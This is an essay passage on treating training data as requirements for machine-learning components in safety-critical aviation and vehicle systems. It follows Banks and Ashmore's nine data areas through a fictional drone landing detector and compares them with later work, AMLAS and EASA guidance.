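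Banks and Ashmore expect synthetic data to be invaluable for robustness cases, because real examples may be dangerous to collect. But a tool that models only normal landings gives the detector no failures to learn from. The developers have to specify how an altimeter fails and what the detector should output when it does, which means writing part of the specification by hand.

### A landing that looks like flight

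Self-consistency (D6) fails if similar inputs have different labels. Banks and Ashmore's example is a very smooth landing in the wet. Spurious reflections make the altimeter read high, and both accelerations are low because the touchdown was gentle. Although only the altimeter reading is false, three of the four inputs resemble those of an aircraft in the air, but the label is "landing".

More data of the same type won't fix this. Suppose that for some set of readings $x$ the aircraft is landing with probability $p$ and otherwise in the air. A classifier that gives one answer for $x$ will be wrong with probability at least

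$$\min(p,\ 1-p).$$

If 100 of 1,000 such records are landings, answering "in the air" every time produces the fewest errors, but it misses all 100 landings. Further recordings would improve the estimate of $p$ but would not lower this minimum error rate. Banks and Ashmore therefore say that developers may have to redesign the system with additional sensors, so that a new variable can separate the two cases.

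One candidate is height from satellite navigation. The Defence Safety Authority criticised Watchkeeper's software for not comparing the laser readings with satellite or barometric height when it first used those readings. Satellite height would distinguish a wet landing from flight at several hundred feet, but perhaps not from the last few metres of an approach. Watchkeeper's window was 20 metres wide partly to allow for errors in satellite height.

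Adding a sensor would also mean rewriting the HLR, which specifies the inputs. The existing recordings might not include the new reading, and then the light aircraft would have to fly again. It could take less work to give the network a few seconds of readings at a time. Airspeed falls after a landing, and an aircraft well below its stalling speed can't stay in the air, so the longer window could help the network recognise a landing, though only after a delay.

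Failing to detect a landing can also be dangerous. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) describes a Watchkeeper that touched down beyond its planned point in June 2018. The computer failed to register the landing, and the drone automatically aborted near the end of the runway and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road into a tree. Forces News doesn't report a smooth touchdown or a wet runway, so the crash illustrates the danger of an undetected landing but not the cause Banks and Ashmore describe.

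The people who label the data can also introduce inconsistency. If the aircraft bounces, one person may label the moment it is off the ground "landing" and another "on approach". Watchkeeper's software had a separate state for a bounce, but the fictional detector has none.

Banks and Ashmore suggest finding inconsistencies with a statistical search for examples that have the same label but come from dissimilar distributions. They describe this as roughly the inverse of detecting adversarial examples, where the distributions are similar but the classification is wrongly different. The search should find the smooth wet landing, which looks unlike other landings. It would probably also find many deliberate robustness cases, such as the landing with a height of 100 feet, so a person would have to review the results. Developers should also search for near-identical readings with different labels,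 because no classifier can resolve those contradictions.

### Standards, target computer and verifiability

Banks and Ashmore regard D7, D8 and D9 as unchanged from traditional safety-related software and don't apply them to the drone. This is debatable for D8. Watchkeeper's landing software ran every 50 milliseconds and checked for a touchdown signal lasting two cycles. A light aircraft's recorder that took one reading a second could miss such a signal, and its data would be a poor match for the drone's computer.

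Banks and Ashmore qualify D9 because training data are meant to produce general behaviour. They say verifiability may therefore mean something different for machine learning, and direct verification may not be possible. This is a large exception to a property they otherwise treat as unchanged.

### Are all nine areas necessary?

Banks and Ashmore note that each of R1 to R7 has at least one corresponding area. They say this suggests that the nine areas are necessary, but doesn't make them sufficient or complete. However, full coverage is evidence that the list leaves out none of the seven properties, not that every area is necessary. To show that an area is necessary, they would have to find a property that no other area covers.

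Banks and Ashmore don't carry out this test, but their table gives enough information to do it. Only D1, D7, D8 and D9 pass, because they are the only areas that correspond to R6, R5, R3 and R4 respectively. Either D3 or D5 covers R1, either D4 or D6 covers R2, and D1 also covers R7. Six areas are enough for all seven properties, and there are four ways to choose them. None of the four includes D2, so by this test developers could ignore bias.

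Surprisingly, Banks and Ashmore also don't mark D1 against R1 (compliance with HLRs) in the table, even though D1 concerns the intent of the HLR. If they did, five areas would be enough.

Dropping any areas on this basis would be a mistake. A mark in the table may mean only that an area contributes to a property, in which case R1 could need both D3 and D5. The landing detector supports that reading, because a large set of correctly labelled landings in every kind of weather, all with working sensors, could satisfy D3 and still leave the network unprepared for a failed altimeter. The case for keeping D2 separate is weaker, because in this example bias and insufficient variety both result from recordings that cover too few conditions.

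Banks and Ashmore conclude that any assurance claim about the requirements of such a system must address all nine areas "as a bare minimum". Their example supports this better than the table does. They also list other considerations, including the source of the data, control over it, how well investigators could audit it afterwards, and how much pre-processing it needs. In this example, the source could matter as much as any of the nine areas, because every recorded landing is by an aircraft other than the drone.

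## How later research and aviation standards have treated the question

Banks and Ashmore ended their paper by encouraging others to test and develop the nine areas. Few seem to have done so while citing the paper, and the only confirmed citation is by Banks and Ashmore. No published critique was found, though a full search of the citation indexes might find one, or more citations. The idea that data carry requirements appears in later work, much of it by people close to Banks and Ashmore. Most of that work adds written requirements above the data and tests the model against them.

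### Who cites the paper, and for what

In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, a talk at the 2021 SafeAI workshop, Ashmore and Banks (2021) list the 2019 paper as an example of a "disciplined approach to requirements specification". They discuss how engineers know that they have tested enough. In conventional safety software, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If every test passes but some code never ran, the requirements are incomplete, the code does something nobody asked for, or tests are missing.

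In their talk, Ashmore and Banks conclude that neural networks meet none of the conditions that make requirements-based testing work. One condition is a complete set of requirements, and they say networks solve "open" problems for which no accurate, complete, unambiguous and verifiable set exists. This does not fit easily with their 2019 paper, because if training data were low-level requirements in the full sense, developers would have a set of requirements to test from. The talk supports a weaker reading of the paper, in which careful work on the data meets only part of the aim of requirements-based testing.

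Several works make similar claims without citing the paper. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey from later in 2019, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say that data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model", and that any assurance argument must therefore consider the data. This is almost exactly Banks and Ashmore's thesis, but Ashmore co-wrote both papers. Bloomfield and colleagues' report for Dstl doesn't cite Banks and Ashmore either.

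AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning that University of York researchers first published in 2021, also has ties to the paper. Banks and Ashmore both commented on a draft of it, and two of its authors, Hawkins and Habli, had helped write the 4+1 principles. Agreement among these works is therefore weak evidence that the paper is right, because the same few people were involved in them.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023), on autonomous vehicles, lists "data as requirements" as an approach alongside natural language, user stories, diagrams and formal methods, and proposes its own table format. This doesn't show that the idea came from Banks and Ashmore, who themselves cite a 2017 paper by Ashmore and Lennon for the point that detailed requirements don't determine what a learned program does.

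### Four properties of data

Where the SafeAI paper has nine areas, the 2019 survey lists four properties that data should have: relevance to the intended use, completeness, balance and accuracy. Data on German road signs, for example, isn't relevant to a car that will drive in Britain.

The most useful addition concerns completeness. Ashmore and colleagues start with the set $I$ of all inputs the model can accept, and pick out three subsets:

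- $O$, the inputs to expect in normal operation
- $F$, the inputs that could arrive when another part of the system has failed
- $A$, the inputs that an attacker might supply

A fly on a camera lens belongs in $O$ and a cracked lens in $F$. For the fictional drone, spurious reflections from a wet strip belong in $O$ and a dead altimeter in $F$. Developers work out what $F$ contains by going through the system's architecture and asking which failures could affect the model's inputs. This would identify the drone's shared navigation unit.

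The survey also gives D3 (sufficiency) a more concrete test. Developers can search the input space for large boxes that contain no training examples. If an input in service falls near the middle of such a box, the system should generally detect that the model had no training data from that region.

Treating balance and completeness separately also helps with the conflict between D2 (no bias) and D5 (robustness). Balance concerns the proportions within the dataset, while completeness concerns how the dataset compares with the world. Bloomfield and colleagues allow training data to contain a higher proportion of rare events than the real environment does, if developers justify the choice. A training set with many failed altimeters isn't harmfully biased merely because altimeters seldom fail.

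Ashmore and colleagues list 11 open problems in data management. One is showing that synthetic data suit the real operating environment and not just the quirks of a simulator. Another is finding a verifiable way to produce samples of failures. The drone example depends on solving both, so Ashmore considered two of its essential steps unsolved in 2019, the year the example was published.

### Written requirements above the data

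Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) has six stages. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say that the 2019 survey provided the initial basis for AMLAS. They illustrate AMLAS with an invented example of a car that has to recognise stop signs from camera images.

The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many images it gets of each one, and how far away it must start braking. This gives them requirements for the detector that would apply whatever technology it used. They translate these first into requirements for the model and then into requirements for the data.

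| Level | Requirements in the stop-sign example |
| --- | --- |
| Detector | Within 80 metres, detect the sign in 95% of frames; report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames; place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
| Data | Images like those from the car's own camera; UK signs only; labelled boxes that contain the whole sign; equal numbers of each type of sign; every viable combination of the listed conditions |

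The last data requirement is demanding. The ranges allow four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones. In the example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also find that their images come from Germany and from a different camera. They remove the signs that don't apply in Britain, and argue that the camera is similar enough because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. Banks and Ashmore needed an argument of this kind for using a light aircraft's landings to train a drone.

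Paterson and colleagues also describe data as "an encoding of component specifications", so their language is close to Banks and Ashmore's. The practical difference is that under AMLAS developers check both the data against the data requirements and the finished model against the model requirements. For the model check, they use verification data collected independently of the model's development, which don't have to be balanced or complete and should contain an unusually large share of difficult but realistic cases.

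Suppose the people labelling the drone's landings mark every bounce as "on approach" instead of "landing". A model that reproduces this mistake complies with the training data but can fail verification under AMLAS if the verification data don't repeat the mistake. For that to happen, the developers would first have to write down what the detector should report during a bounce and how often it may be wrong.

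Written requirements can also lose the original intent on the way down. Average precision combines precision (the share of reported signs that are real) with recall (the share of real signs that the model finds). For one type of sign, it is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr.$$

A model that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90. It meets the model requirement but misses 10% of the signs, twice what the detector requirement allows. A developer therefore needs to show, as Paterson and colleagues say, that the threshold satisfies all three detector requirements. They also suggest comparing candidate models directly on missed and false detections.

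### The difficulty of deriving the numbers

Under AMLAS, developers write safety requirements for the model, but the guidance gives little detail on how to do it. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call this a significant gap, though Hawkins helped to create AMLAS. They consider a full specification of a learned component impractical. Like Salay and Czarnecki, they prefer a partial one, and they want monitoring in service to cover what it leaves out. They admit that it is hard to say how much specification is enough.

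Their survey also includes an experiment relevant to D6 (self-consistency), in which Kulesza and colleagues had people label a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, people gave the same label only 81% of the time. Labelling web pages differs from labelling landings, where instruments can help to settle the answer. But if labels are requirements, people may write different requirements from month to month without noticing.

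In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to derive numerical requirements for a system that keeps a car in its lane at 31 metres per second, or about 70 mph. They start from a limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour on the probability that the car leaves its safe area. From this they derive a requirement that the error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then derive requirements for the model, including an accuracy of at least 0.889, and record a justification for each link between requirements.

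The step to 0.889 is the weakest. If errors in successive frames were independent, a model that was wrong 11.1% of the time would be wrong in 143 frames running with probability

$$0.111^{143} \approx 10^{-136},$$

and nobody would need to worry. But successive images of the same worn lane marking look alike, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for this by assuming that errors become more likely as a run continues. Their calculation gives a maximum error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, citing protections elsewhere in the system and validation results. This allows about four times as many errors as the calculation did, so the final figure depends heavily on judgement.

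Another of their requirements limits the mean squared error in the position of detected lanes to 0.66 metres. Squared error is measured in square metres, though, and a mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.66} \approx 0.81 \text{ metres}.$$

This is larger than the 0.66-metre limit the requirement is supposed to protect. The mistake supports using written requirements, because a reviewer can find it with a calculator. A comparable mistake in a set of labelled images would be much harder to spot.

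### Reliability under expected conditions

Banks later worked on numerical claims about the trained model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, co-written with Dong and colleagues and first released in 2021. Paterson and colleagues describe it as a safety-case template that emphasises quantities. Engineers using it search systematically for ways the system could deviate from its intended behaviour, then use fault trees, which show how small failures combine into large ones, to assign probabilities to the learned component's failures.

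To estimate how reliable the model is, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells. The probability of failure that Pai sums over single inputs then becomes a sum over cells,

$$\sum_i O_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $O_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. The values of $O_i$ make up the operational profile, a description of the conditions to expect in service.

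Suppose that 2% of the drone's landings are smooth and wet, and that the detector misses 30% of those. They add $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$ to the probability of missing a landing. The developers may have filled a fifth of the training set with such landings to help the network learn, but that proportion affects the sum only through $\lambda_i$.

This kind of evidence addresses P3 and P4+1, the principles on implementation and on matching confidence to risk, which the 2019 paper mostly set aside. But it depends on a believable operational profile, and developers of a new drone may have little idea how often it will land on wet ground. A mistake in $O_i$ would cause an error in the reliability claim.

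### Aviation standards

A joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is dealing with the same problem in a new document, ARP6983/ED-324. The committee chose to write a separate standard mainly because existing guidance expects engineers to refine requirements until they can write code from them, while a learned model gets its behaviour from data.

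The August 2025 draft covers only offline supervised learning, which excludes models that keep learning in service. It also goes no higher than design assurance level (DAL) C, the middle of aviation's five levels. The drone's detector would fit the first limit, since its developers train it before flight. Ashmore's thrust-reverser logic, if built with machine learning, would need a level above C because an error in flight could be catastrophic. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

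The European regulator EASA has taken a position closer to AMLAS than to Banks and Ashmore. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks applicants to write "data quality requirements", most of which have a counterpart among the nine areas.

| What EASA's data quality requirements cover | Closest areas in Banks and Ashmore |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance to the intended use | D1 (intent) |
| Completeness and representativeness | D2 (bias), D3 (sufficiency), part of D5 (robustness) |
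| Format, accuracy and resolution | D4 (correctness) |
| How people annotate the data | D4 (correctness), D6 (self-consistency) |
| Protection against corruption | Part of D4 (data poisoning) |
| Origin, and traceability through each processing step | None, though the paper lists source, control and pre-processing as other considerations |
| Independence of training, validation and test data | None |

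The last row shows the most important difference. Banks and Ashmore's areas all concern the data that shape the model, so a developer could satisfy them all without setting aside any data for testing. EASA's list has no direct counterpart to D7 (standards) or D8 (target computer).

EASA published proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a further concept paper in June 2026. Proposed rules don't bind applicants until the agency adopts them, and a concept paper is only guidance.
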